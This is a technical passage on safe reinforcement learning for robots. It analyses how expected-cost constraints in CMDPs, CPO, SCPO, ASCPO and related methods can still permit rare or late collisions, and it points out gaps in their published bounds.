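The multiplier rises while the measured cost is over the limit and falls while it is under, at a speed set by the learning rate $\alpha$. It carries over from one round to the next, so it can lag behind the policy. Suppose $\alpha=0.01$ and the robot discovers a fast route with an expected cost 50 above the limit, which stays attractive until the multiplier reaches 5. Starting from zero, the multiplier rises by 0.5 per round, so the robot may use the route for about ten rounds. A higher learning rate shortens the delay but can overcorrect and make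 the policy too cautious. Starting with a high multiplier does not solve the problem either. Achiam and colleagues argue that the multiplier may fall during a safe period, and the robot may then learn a new costly behaviour faster than the multiplier can rise again.

Primal-dual methods guarantee a feasible policy only at convergence, which training may not reach, and they don't limit how far earlier iterates may exceed the cost limit $d$. CPO recalculates its Lagrange multiplier from scratch at every update, using the current excess over $d$ and the current gradients, so it can respond to a violation immediately. This is also why its theory can analyze each update separately.

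Despite CPO's theoretical advantage, its first author later turned to other methods. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) reports that tests on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, exposed CPO's limits and led the thesis to PID Lagrangian methods. These use a standard technique from control engineering to set the multiplier from the current excess and its rate of change as well as the accumulated excess, so that it responds sooner and swings less. Tangri and Calliess note that Lagrangian methods still offer no bound on violations during training.

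## Worked cases of harm that a limit on expected cost permits

Suppose training works perfectly, with no slack, so that the final policy's expected cost exactly equals its limit. The wheeled robot now has a graded cost, from 0.1 for brushing an obstacle to 10 or more for a hard collision, and a limit of $d=10$ per episode. It can still do serious harm in four ways.

### Many small costs or one large one

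One policy has the robot brush along a wall for the first 100 steps of every episode, at a cost of 0.1 per step. Another has it touch nothing until a single collision that costs 10. Ignoring discounting, both totals are 10, so the constraint permits both policies and the algorithm will choose whichever earns more reward. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the 100 touches add up to about 6.3, and the collision costs less than that if it happens at step 46 or later.

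Squaring the cost helps a little. The touches then add up to 1 and the collision to 100, so a limit of 1 rules out a policy that collides in every episode. But the limit still permits a policy with one such collision in every 100 episodes, because its squared cost also averages 1 per episode.

### A disaster in one episode out of a hundred

Suppose one episode in 100 has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of zero. The mean is 10, but the CVaR of the worst 1 percent is 1,000. A policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode has the same mean and a CVaR of 10. This is an extreme instance of Kim and Oh's point about policies with equal means and different variances.

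The limit does restrict how often disasters happen. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative cost with a mean of at most $d$ reaches $x$ with probability at most $d/x$, so a disaster costing 1,000 can happen in at most 1 percent of episodes. The policy above reaches that maximum, so a robot running it for 50 episodes a day would have a disaster every two days on average. Guaranteeing a rate of at most one in a million would require a limit of 0.001, which a policy already reaches by brushing an obstacle once in 100 episodes.

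Rare disasters also make the measured cost misleading. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses 20,000 steps per update, which is 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. About 82 percent of such batches would contain no disaster and have a measured cost of 0, and the rest would have a measured cost of 50 or more. The policy would therefore appear well within its limit in most updates and far over it in the rest, although its true cost stayed the same.

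### A collision late in the episode

At $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 500 has about 0.0066 times the weight of one at the start. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second reaches that step in ten seconds. It could have a collision with a cost of 1,500 at step 500 of every episode and still meet the limit of 10. Postponing a collision by 69 steps halves its contribution, so an algorithm can satisfy the constraint by delaying harm. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 doesn't remove the problem, because step 5,000 then has about the same weight as step 500 has at 0.99.

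Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, make this objection and constrain the long-run average cost per step instead:

$$\bar J_C(\pi)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le l$$

Here $l$ is the limit on average cost, and every step has the same weight. CPO's bound becomes useless as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the paper derives one that depends on how quickly the robot's long-run behaviour settles under a given policy.

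This solves the problem of late collisions but leaves some slack, proportional to $\sqrt{2(\delta+V)}$, where $V$ is the square of the amount by which the current policy exceeds its limit. The experiments use $\delta=0.0001$, so an excess of 0.1 per step makes the slack about ten times larger than it would be with no excess. ACPO violated its limit more in Grid and Bottleneck, the two most complex simulated tasks, than in the simpler ones.

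The published bound also appears to be too small. It contains the factor $(1-\lambda)^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the robot's transition probabilities and is close to 1 when the robot moves slowly between regions. For example, a robot might move between a safe area and a hazard area, crossing in either direction with probability 0.01 per step if it uses a slow action and 0.91 if it uses a fast one. It always uses the slow action in the safe area and uses the fast action 1 percent of the time in the hazard area, so it spends about 34 percent of its time there. If a new policy never uses the fast action, that share rises to 50 percent. The total variation distance between the two policies is 0.01 in the hazard area and zero in the safe area, or about 0.0034 on average, and the factor is at most about 7.1. The inequality behind the bound multiplies these two numbers, so it allows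 the share to rise by only about 2.4 percentage points, to about 37 percent. Using $1/(1-\lambda)$ instead fixes this example but increases the slack.

Averaging over time does not solve the first two problems either. A collision costing 1,000 once every 100,000 steps has the same average as a cost of 0.01 at every step, and a single collision in an endless run has no effect on the average. The theory rules out this last case by assuming ergodicity, which here means that the robot keeps returning to every state under any policy. Wachi and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails in practice, because a robot may be unable to recover on its own after a catastrophe. In a finite model with a hazard state, the assumption would also mean that every policy eventually enters the hazard, so no policy could have an average cost of zero.

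### A dangerous starting position

Suppose the robot starts from one of 100 positions with equal probability. From 99 of them it never incurs a cost, and from the last it always has a collision with a cost of 1,000. The mean cost is again 10. The costs have the same distribution as in the case of rare disasters, so a CVaR limit, like a limit on the mean, permits both policies or neither. But if an owner keeps the charging dock at the last position, the robot always starts there and every run ends in a collision.

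In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) identify this gap and note that constraints on percentiles share it. They require the expected total cost to stay within $d$ from each starting state separately, except for starting states that no policy can make safe. Their example is emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so a collision with an obstacle 30 metres ahead is unavoidable.

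The algorithm replaces the single Lagrange multiplier with a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each starting state. If no policy is safe from a state, its multiplier keeps growing, so an engineer can identify that state as infeasible. If every starting state can be made safe, a policy that meets the limit from each of them also meets it on average, but a policy that meets it on average can still exceed it from some starting states.

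Ma and colleagues also claim, under convexity assumptions, that their constraint yields at least as much reward as the average constraint. When every starting state is feasible, the average constraint permits every policy that theirs does and possibly more, so the claim can be true only if the two rewards are equal.

The paper's term "statewise safety" can be misleading because the limit applies to the expected total cost from each starting state, so a single step can still have a very high cost. From any start, the robot may have one hard collision, a rare disaster, or one that happens late.

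### What changes when the limit is zero

All four cases depend on a positive limit. If costs are never negative and $d=0$, a policy meets the limit only if, with probability 1, the robot incurs no cost at any step. Discounting does not change this, because every weight $\gamma^t$ is positive. A disaster with probability 0.01 would put the expected total above the limit, and so would a collision with a weight of 0.0066. The argument does not cover starting positions that never occur in the training problem.

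An expected-cost limit can therefore express a hard constraint, which lets Wagner and colleagues pose hard constraints as ordinary CMDPs. This also works for a single-step limit $w$ above zero if the engineer counts only the excess, $\max(0,\,C_t-w)$, as cost. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) applies the same conversion to a function that is positive in unsafe states. Costs must never be negative, though, because ten safe steps with a cost of −0.1 each would cancel out a collision with a cost of 1.

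This is a good answer to the claim that CMDPs cannot describe strict safety. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) also notes that strictly satisfying a limit of zero means being safe at every step. In practice, the problem is training a policy that reaches zero cost. In the paper's Safety Gym tests, a limit of 0.5 brought the average cost down to about 0.5. With a limit of zero, neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian, a primal-dual method, reached zero violations, even after convergence.

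#### Almost zero is a different guarantee

If the expected cost is 0.01 instead of zero, one episode in 100,000 can still have a cost of 1,000. Many robot policies cannot reach an expected cost of exactly zero because they add random noise to every command. Wagner and colleagues use Gaussian noise, which gives every range of commands some probability. If even one small range of command sequences leads into a hazard, the policy's expected cost is positive. An engineer can switch off the noise after training, but the robot then runs a different policy from the one the algorithm constrained.

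The trust region can have a similar effect. Wagner and colleagues measure the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, the opposite direction from the formula given earlier. This divergence is infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action the old one might take, so updates can make an unsafe action ever less likely but never impossible. Their theorem therefore shows that, for finite problems and exact calculations, expected cost approaches zero over infinitely many updates.

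#### Clean data cannot confirm zero

After 300 episodes without a violation, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that the violation rate is below about 1 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

Learning is also harder when violations are rare. In the navigation tasks of Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the cost is 1 when the robot touches a hazard and 0 for a near miss. Wagner and colleagues suggest that these sparse costs, together with noisy gradients, partly explain why no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

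He and colleagues tried a denser cost that penalizes every movement towards the nearest obstacle. CPO then quickly reached zero violations but lost much of its reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and kept a good reward. With this cost, a limit of zero would forbid the robot from even approaching an obstacle.

#### Safe policies that do nothing useful

A new policy almost always exceeds a zero limit, so CPO starts with recovery steps, which ignore reward. In a small example from Wagner and colleagues, a corridor contains a reward and a hazard that the robot can avoid. The best policy enters the corridor and avoids the hazard. An untrained robot enters 10 percent of the time and sometimes hits the hazard. Entering less often reduces the expected cost, so CPO never makes entering more likely, even after the robot has become good at avoiding the hazard. The robot's reward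 stays at or below a tenth of the maximum.

Their simulations show a similar tradeoff. In a task where a car earns reward by driving in a circle within boundaries, CPO with a limit of zero completed 99 percent of episodes without a violation but earned little reward. With a limit of 15, its reward from violation-free episodes was almost nine times higher, but only 54 percent of episodes were violation-free.

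SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region (75 percent in the main experiments), so the rest of the policy change can go towards increasing reward. In finite problems where a zero-cost policy exists, the exact version of the algorithm converges to zero cost and to the highest reward possible at zero cost. In practice, the trained policies still had a violation in 21 to 34 percent of episodes on the harder navigation tasks.

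A negative limit is a cruder remedy. He et al. found that CPO with a limit of −1 reached zero violations but got much less reward. No policy can meet a negative limit when costs are non-negative, so CPO keeps reducing cost and never optimizes reward. The same change made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

Primal-dual methods have a different problem at zero. Their multiplier changes in proportion to $J_C(\pi_k)-d$, which can no longer be negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Zhang and colleagues explain that a large multiplier produces large gradients and unstable training. They instead choose a target $z$ for the task cost $J$, the quantity the robots should minimise, and train the policy to minimise

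$$\max\{h(\pi),\;J(\pi)-z\}$$

where $h(\pi)$ is positive if the policy violates the safety constraint. They then look for the smallest $z$ at which this maximum is no greater than zero. Because $z$ is subtracted and does not multiply anything, a large value does not inflate the gradients.

Some "zero violation" results guarantee only that the expected cost stays within a limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) gives such a guarantee, with high probability, for a positive limit. It assumes that the engineer already knows a strictly safe policy, one with an expected cost below the limit, so the guarantee does not cover a limit of zero, where no such policy exists.

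### When a cumulative budget is the right measure

A limit on total cost makes sense when the harm itself adds up, and wear is the clearest example. If a gearbox can take 10,000 units of wear and must last for 1,000 missions, the robot can average 10 units per mission. Wear varies between missions, but the variation mostly cancels out. If missions are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5 units, the total has a standard deviation of only about 158. The cost should be undiscounted, and it must measure damage, which may not be proportional to load. The life of a ball bearing, for instance, falls with roughly the cube of the load.

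A limit on expected energy use can let a robot run out of power during a mission, although Wagner and colleagues consider such a limit suitable for a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. Suppose the battery holds 100 units, and the robot needs 50 units on nine missions out of ten and 150 on the tenth. The average is 60, which is within the budget, yet the robot runs out of power on 10 percent of its missions. An expected limit is suitable for controlling the electricity bill, but preventing the battery from running out requires a limit on the total energy used in every mission. *Saute RL* (2022) formulates this stricter requirement and handles it by adding the remaining budget to the robot's state.

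Heat accumulates too, but some of it escapes over time, so a motor that produces a given amount of heat in one minute gets much hotter than one that produces it over an hour. A cumulative budget is a fair approximation of a temperature limit if the motor barely cools during an episode. Otherwise, the engineer should include the temperature in the state and limit it at every step.

A cumulative budget is usually a poor way to limit collisions. Zhao, He and colleagues point out that whether a car is colliding depends on its current state, not its history, so an hour of careful driving doesn't make a later crash acceptable. Minor, repairable contacts can be an exception. If each scratched box costs a warehouse five dollars, the expected total may be exactly what the owner cares about.

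It is hard to say what a positive cost limit would mean for serious collisions. Safety Gymnasium experiments often use a limit of 25 per episode. Wagner and colleagues report that the level of violation needed for learning to progress was about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit. An engineer who sets the cost limit according to what learning requires is adjusting it to the difficulty of training, so it is a poor guide to how many collisions would be acceptable.

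## State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization and the worst step of an episode

A limit on expected total cost permits a hard collision if the rest of the episode incurs little cost, or if the collision comes late enough for discounting to shrink its cost. In State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), Zhao, Chen and colleagues limit the cost of the worst step instead. SCPO reuses CPO's trust-region update, which works only for costs that add up over an episode, so it first rewrites the maximum cost as a sum.

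### From a thousand limits to one

The direct approach would give every step its own constraint, or about 1,000 constraints in the paper's experiments, where episodes last up to 1,000 steps. Zhao, Chen and colleagues estimate that, even if reward and cost were linear in the policy's parameters, the time needed to solve such a problem would grow faster than the square of the combined number of parameters and steps. Each constraint would also have little data, because the experiments collect only 30,000 steps per update, or 30 full-length episodes, and each episode gives only one sample of the cost at a given step.

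Every step of an episode stays within $w$ exactly when the most expensive step does, so a single limit on the maximum is enough. To turn the maximum into a sum, SCPO keeps track of the largest cost so far, $M_t$, and charges the robot only for exceeding it:

$$D_t=\max\{C_t-M_t,\;0\}$$

The first charge is simply the first cost. An episode with costs of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7 works out as follows.

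| Step | Cost $C_t$ | Largest earlier cost $M_t$ | Charge $D_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | none | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The charges add up to 0.7, the largest cost. The total equals the largest cost in any episode, because each charge is the amount by which the running maximum rises at that step.

How much a step adds to the running maximum depends on the costs of earlier steps. A cost of 0.4 adds 0.3 at step 1 of this episode, but it would add nothing after step 3. A value function whose only inputs are the robot's position and speed can't distinguish these situations, so SCPO includes the running maximum in the state, which becomes $\hat s=(s,M)$. Zhao, Chen and colleagues call the result a maximum Markov decision process (MMDP).

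SCPO adds up the charges without discounting, over an episode of at most $H+1$ steps, though it still discounts rewards. If it discounted the charges at $\gamma=0.99$, the four charges would add up to about 0.688, and a collision at step 500 would again lose more than 99 percent of its weight.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control engineering, computes the largest future cost from each state directly, without tracking a running maximum or summing its increases. Zhao, Li and colleagues note that the two methods give the same value at the start of an episode. They prefer the sum because existing trust-region proofs apply to sums, and they know of no learning-based reachability method that also bounds its error.

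The change addresses two of the four worked cases of harm. A limit of 1 on the maximum permits a policy that makes a hundred light touches along a wall (maximum 0.1) and rules out one that has a single hard collision (maximum 10). A collision late in the episode also counts in full.

SCPO's constraint also doesn't count harm that is no worse than the worst step so far. Once the robot has had a step with a cost of 0.7, it can repeat that step for the rest of the episode without adding to the total that SCPO limits. If the cost is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, only the first step inside adds to that total, and the constraint gives the robot no reason to leave. A policy that takes $M_t$ as an input could even learn to drive more carelessly after its first violation. The constraint is therefore unsuitable for limiting wear or time spent in danger. Zhou and colleagues, who use the same cost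 increments for robot hands, also keep a cumulative limit on the same cost function.

### The theorem and the update

Write $J_D(\pi)$ for the expected sum of the charges, which is the expected maximum state-wise cost $\mathbb{E}[M]$. Theorem 1 of the SCPO paper bounds how much this can rise from one policy to another:

$$J_D(\pi')-J_D(\pi)\le\sum_{\hat s}\bar d^{\pi}(\hat s)\Big[\bar A_D(\hat s)+2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\,D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[\hat s]\Big]$$

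Here $\bar d^{\pi}(\hat s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $\hat s$ per episode under the old policy. $\bar A_D(\hat s)$ is the new policy's average advantage in that state, calculated from the charges, and $\epsilon_D$ is the largest absolute value of $\bar A_D$ over all states. As in CPO's Corollary 2, the first term is a prediction from old rollouts and the second is the worst-case error.

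The proof also follows CPO's. It first derives the inequality for discounted charges over a finite episode, where the coefficient contains a sum of discount weights. It then lets $\gamma$ rise to 1, where the sum equals $H+1$. Both sides are continuous in $\gamma$, so the inequality still holds in the limit.

For this to work, the state must indicate how much of the episode is left, because a robot with 900 steps to go has more chances to raise its maximum than one with 10. The paper's augmented state contains the running maximum but not the time step, which would provide this information.

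SCPO's update looks for the policy in the trust region with the highest average reward advantage that also satisfies

$$J_D(\pi_k)+\sum_{\hat s}\bar d^{\pi_k}(\hat s)\,\bar A_D(\hat s)+2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}\;\le\;w$$

Proposition 1 states that the next iterate then meets the limit exactly: $J_D(\pi_{k+1})\le w$. The table compares this with CPO's guarantee.

| | CPO | SCPO |
|---|---|---|
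| Quantity limited | Expected discounted total cost | Expected maximum state-wise cost |
| Episode length in the proof | Unlimited | At most $H+1$ steps |
| Discounting of costs | Yes | No |
| Slack term | $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ | $2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}$ |
| Place of the slack | Outside the constraint, as a possible excess | Inside the constraint, as a safety margin |
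| Guarantee for the next iterate | Cost at most $d$ plus the slack | Expected maximum at most $w$ |

Placing the slack inside the constraint gives a stronger guarantee but allows only smaller steps. Achiam and colleagues considered such an update for CPO and dropped it for that reason. With $H=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.02$, the values in the SCPO experiments, the slack is about $200\,\epsilon_D$. If the limit is 0.1 and the current policy has an expected maximum of 0.05, a candidate's average advantage may not exceed 0.00025 in any state, even if its predicted cost does not rise.

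If the current policy already meets the limit, an update is always possible. A policy's average advantage over itself is zero in every state, so keeping the current policy makes both $\epsilon_D$ and the slack zero.

### An average of worst steps

Proposition 1 limits the mean cost of the worst step over many episodes. This is stricter than limiting the mean cost of each step separately, but individual episodes can still exceed the limit. Within one episode, limiting the maximum cost is equivalent to limiting the cost of every step, but this is no longer true once the algorithm averages the maximum over episodes. The abstract of the journal version correctly describes the guarantee as constraint satisfaction "in expectation" (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024).

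The meaning of the average depends on the cost function, and the paper's tasks include two kinds. In the pillar tasks, the cost is 1 when the robot touches a pillar and 0 otherwise, so the expected maximum is the probability of any contact in an episode, however long the episode lasts.

In the hazard tasks, the cost is the depth to which the robot has entered a circular hazard zone, measured from its edge. The expected maximum is then the average deepest entry. Markov's inequality converts it into a bound on probability, for any non-negative cost and any $x>0$:

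$$P(M\ge x)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[M]}{x}\le\frac{w}{x}$$

With $w=0.01$, the robot goes 0.1 or deeper into a hazard in at most 10 percent of episodes. Lowering that limit to 1 percent requires $w=0.001$. The inequality can't bound the chance that the robot enters a hazard, because a robot could cross the edge by 0.001 in every episode and still have an expected maximum of only 0.001.

When the cost has a known maximum, the average also gives a lower bound on how often violations happen. If each hazard has a radius of 0.2, the cost of entering one is at most 0.2, so an expected maximum cost of 0.05 means the robot enters a hazard in at least a quarter of its episodes.

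The other two worked cases of harm, the rare disaster and the dangerous starting position, remain because both have an expected maximum cost of 10, the same as a policy whose worst step has a cost of exactly 10 in every episode. Zhao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only in expectation and that violations are still possible in deployment. Their follow-up algorithm, ASCPO, also accounts for the variance of the maximum.

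Proposition 1 also assumes the exact value of $J_D(\pi_k)$ is available, but in practice the algorithm estimates it from a batch of rollouts. If a policy touches a pillar in 1 percent of its episodes, about 74 percent of 30-episode batches will contain no contact, and the expected maximum estimated from those batches will be zero.

### A zero limit and a slack of 200ε

All the constrained algorithms in the SCPO experiments have a cost limit of zero, which is a hard test for an update with a built-in safety margin. If the current policy never incurs a cost, any change to it has a predicted cost of zero or more, so the constraint permits only changes that leave $\epsilon_D$ at zero. Because $\epsilon_D$ is a maximum over all states, even changing the policy in a state the robot never visits may violate the constraint.

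If the current policy violates the limit, a large predicted improvement could in principle outweigh the slack. But Proposition 1 would then imply that the new policy has no violations, which a policy that adds random noise to its commands can seldom achieve. At a limit of zero, the theoretical update will therefore almost never have a solution that usefully changes the policy.

The paper has two fallbacks, both adapted from CPO. When the constraint has no solution, SCPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. It also relaxes the test in the line search, using the excess

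$$c=J_D(\pi_k)+2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\delta/2}-w$$

A step passes if it raises the predicted cost by no more than $\max(-c,0)$. When $w=0$, $c$ is never negative, so a step passes if it does not raise the predicted cost. With these settings, the exact constraint is enough to cause infeasible updates, even without the approximation errors to which Zhao, Chen and colleagues attribute them.

With the slack at its theoretical size, nearly every update would be a recovery step, and training would ignore reward, much as CPO's did when He and colleagues set its limit to −1. But SCPO's simulated robots learned to reach their goals, so the code probably uses a much smaller slack, or none. The SCPO paper gives no procedure for estimating $\epsilon_D$, which depends on a policy that the algorithm has not yet chosen.

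Zhao, Chen and colleagues also plot the true expected maximum against the upper estimate from the previous iterate, in a task where a simulated point-mass robot must avoid eight hazards. The true value ranges from 0.01 to 0.05, and the estimate stays about 0.001 above it, apart from a brief overlap early in training. They take this as evidence that the theoretical bound is tight.

But if the estimate included the full slack, a gap of 0.001 would mean an $\epsilon_D$ of roughly 0.000005, unless a predicted fall in cost cancelled most of the slack. In the earlier example, a robot at the edge of a hazard drives ahead 53.5 percent of the time instead of 50. Even if the cost advantages were a tenth as large as in that example, $\epsilon_D$ would be at least 0.007 and the slack at least 1.4, which is 28 times the largest true value in the plot. The plot is good evidence that the prediction from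 old rollouts was accurate in this task, but weak evidence about the worst-case bound.

### The missing horizon factor

CPO's slack contains the horizon factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ twice, while SCPO's contains the episode length only once. SCPO's Theorem 1 has two factors of episode length because it multiplies $H+1$ by a sum over all the states in an episode. The second factor disappears when the SCPO paper replaces total variation distance with KL divergence.

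Achiam and colleagues justify this replacement with Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities, and they use state weights that sum to 1. In SCPO the weights $\bar d$ are expected numbers of visits, and they sum to $H+1$. The paper nevertheless uses the same inequality:

$$\sum_{\hat s}\bar d(\hat s)\,D_{TV}[\hat s]\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_{\hat s}\bar d(\hat s)\,D_{KL}[\hat s]}$$

This is false in general. Suppose a policy turns left half the time at each of 1,001 steps, and a new policy turns left 55 percent of the time. The total variation distance is 0.05 per step and the KL divergence is about 0.005. The left-hand side is then about 50 and the right-hand side about 1.6. With weights that sum to $H+1$, the correct calculation is

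$$\sum_{\hat s}\bar d\,D_{TV}\le\sum_{\hat s}\bar d\,\sqrt{\tfrac12D_{KL}}\le\sqrt{H+1}\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_{\hat s}\bar d\,D_{KL}}$$

where the second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The extra factor $\sqrt{H+1}$ is about 32 at a horizon of 1,000, and it brings the right-hand side of the example up to 50. If the rest of the proof stays as it is, the slack must grow by the same factor, from $200\,\epsilon_D$ to about $6{,}300\,\epsilon_D$.

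#### A different proof of the printed slack

The printed slack can be rescued by comparing whole episodes instead of single states. Both policies face the same starting positions and the same physics, so the KL divergence between their distributions over entire episodes is just the sum of the divergences at each step. (This sum uses the divergence from the old policy to the new one, the opposite direction from SCPO's, but the two are nearly equal for small changes.)

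Suppose the sum is at most $\delta$. Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to the whole episode, gives a total variation distance of at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. The state distributions at any step can't differ by more than the episode distributions do, so the shift in visits over $H+1$ steps is at most $2(H+1)\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Multiplying by $\epsilon_D$ gives exactly the slack in the paper.

This argument also repairs SCPO's guarantee on reward. Proposition 2 of the SCPO paper limits the fall in expected reward at each update to $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is now the largest average reward advantage. But the paper derives this bound from a theorem with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator, as in CPO's, which permits a fall 100 times larger at $\gamma=0.99$. Comparing whole episodes gives the smaller bound stated in Proposition 2.

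#### What δ limits in practice

The fix works only if $\delta$ limits the sum of the divergences over an episode, as it does in the paper's formulas. In CPO, $\delta$ limits the average over visited states. The paper uses $\delta = 0.02$ for both CPO and SCPO and says that the baseline algorithms received equivalent trust-region updates. This suggests that SCPO's code also limits the average.

An average of 0.02 per step adds up to about 20 over a full episode, so the whole-episode argument also gives a slack of $6{,}300\,\epsilon_D$. This is worse than the bound without a trust region. The state distributions at any one step can't differ by more than a total variation distance of 1, and the first state is the same under both policies, so the slack can't exceed $2{,}000\,\epsilon_D$ whatever the new policy does. With an averaged $\delta$, the trust region improves on this bound only if $\delta$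 is below about 0.002.

A finer calculation helps very little. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the same kind of undiscounted, finite problem for language models, where each step is one token. If the divergence is at most $\delta$ at every step, the distance between the state distributions at step $t$ is at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$, and the total error grows as the episode length to the power 3/2. At $\delta=0.02$, this bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, after about 100 steps. Holding it at 1 from then on and summing over 1,000 steps gives a slack of about $1{,}900\,\epsilon_D$.

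Similarly, Theorem 1 computes the predicted change in cost by summing the advantages over the episode, whereas the pseudocode uses an expectation over sampled states. If the program averages over those states and nothing else rescales the result, the predicted change is too small by a factor of up to 1,000. OmniSafe's CPO code appears to have a similar mismatch.

Proposition 1 therefore can't support a claim of zero violations at the settings used in the experiments, so such a claim has to be based on measured results. This doesn't show that SCPO trains unsafe policies, and CPO's worst case is often at least as pessimistic.

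### Learning a value that is nearly always zero

SCPO trains a neural network to predict the remaining charges from each state, meaning how much further the running maximum will rise. In the four-step episode above, the correct predictions are 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. If the episode lasts another 996 steps without a cost above 0.7, the correct prediction for each of those steps is zero. The correct prediction is also zero at every step of an episode without violations.

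A network that predicts zero everywhere would therefore have a mean squared error of only about 0.001 on this episode, while giving no warning of danger. The problem is milder for an ordinary total cost, because its targets become zero only after the last cost of the episode, whereas SCPO's targets become zero as soon as the worst step is over.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues deal with this by randomly discarding zero targets until they are about as numerous as the nonzero ones. In a test with a simulated drone and eight spherical hazards, this sub-sampling led to higher rewards and lower costs than training without it, with costs converging to nearly zero. They tried repeating the nonzero targets instead, but the results were not promising.

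Sub-sampling the zero targets distorts the predictions. Suppose 5 percent of all targets are nonzero, so the algorithm keeps about one in 19 of the zero targets. In a state where the maximum later rises by 0.5 in 2 percent of episodes, the correct value is 0.01. After sub-sampling, nonzero targets make up about 28 percent of the data for that state, and the network learns a value of about 0.14.

Such overestimates may make the robot more cautious, because dangerous states stand out more. They could also make it less cautious, since overestimated cost gradients led CPO to take unsafe steps. The drone test suggests that the benefit outweighs the harm in that task, but the theorem assumes correct advantages, so it doesn't cover distorted ones.

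### The advice to add a safety monitor

Zhao, Chen and colleagues warn that reaching zero violations in practice requires careful tuning of the network structure, learning rate and cost limit, and that poor implementation or training can still produce violations. For safety-critical uses, they strongly recommend adding an explicit safety monitor, such as control saturation, which caps the robot's commands.

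This advice is sensible, but it weakens part of the case for SCPO. Earlier, "State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization" criticises methods that pair a policy with a learned safety monitor, because an imperfect monitor lets violations through, and it presents SCPO as a way to do without one. To eliminate the remaining risk "completely", as the paper puts it, a monitor would need reliable knowledge of how the robot moves, which SCPO is designed not to require.

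Control saturation alone is much weaker than that. Capping a robot's speed at half a metre per second makes a collision less severe, but the robot can still drive into a person. To prevent the collision, the monitor must also account for the person's position and the robot's stopping distance.

Adding a monitor after training also changes the policy that the robot runs. If the monitor blocks a turn, the robot may reach states that were rare in its training rollouts, where the learned policy has had little practice. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) instead combines the policy with a safety filter during training, in an algorithm called S-3PO. The filter corrects unsafe actions, and the constraint applies to the "imaginary" violations that it prevented, so the policy learns to avoid them itself. The evaluation then runs the policy without the filter. An engineer following the advice in the SCPO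 paper would leave the filter on for a real robot.

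## Bounds on the probability and tail of violations

A limit on average cost allows rare episodes with very high costs, because 99 episodes with zero cost and one with a cost of 1,000 have the same mean as 100 episodes with a cost of 10. Three trust-region methods also account for variation in cost. ASCPO limits the maximum state-wise cost, while TRC (Kim and Oh) and Canary (from *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*) limit the total cost of an episode. All three estimate a mean and a variance from rollouts, but each uses them differently to assess bad episodes.

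### Cantelli's inequality

Two of the methods rely on the same result from probability theory. Let $X$ be a random cost with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For any $\lambda>0$, Cantelli's inequality states that

$$P(X\ge\mu+\lambda)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}$$

To prove this, note that for any $u\ge0$, if $X-\mu$ is at least $\lambda$, then $(X-\mu+u)^2$ is at least $(\lambda+u)^2$. The mean of that square is $\sigma^2+u^2$, so Markov's inequality bounds the probability by $(\sigma^2+u^2)/(\lambda+u)^2$. Setting $u=\sigma^2/\lambda$ minimizes this bound and gives the result.

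A policy whose episodes cost 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, therefore reaches a cost of 10 in at most 2 percent of episodes. If the costs followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the probability would be about one in a trillion. The inequality is so much weaker because it holds for every distribution with the same mean and variance. Tangri and Calliess note that no bound using only the mean and variance can be tighter. The rare disaster shows why, since its mean is 10 and its variance is 9,900, which gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the chance of reaching 1,000, equal to the true probability.

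To keep the probability of a violation at or below $\beta$, the limit must be at least $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ standard deviations above the mean. This is 4.4 standard deviations for a probability of 5 percent, 7 for 2 percent and about 32 for 0.1 percent.

### ASCPO and the variance of the worst step

ASCPO takes over SCPO's construction, which rewrites the largest single-step cost $M$ as a sum of charges. It then adds a multiple of the variance to the mean:

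$$\mathbb{E}[M]+k\,\mathrm{Var}[M]\le w$$

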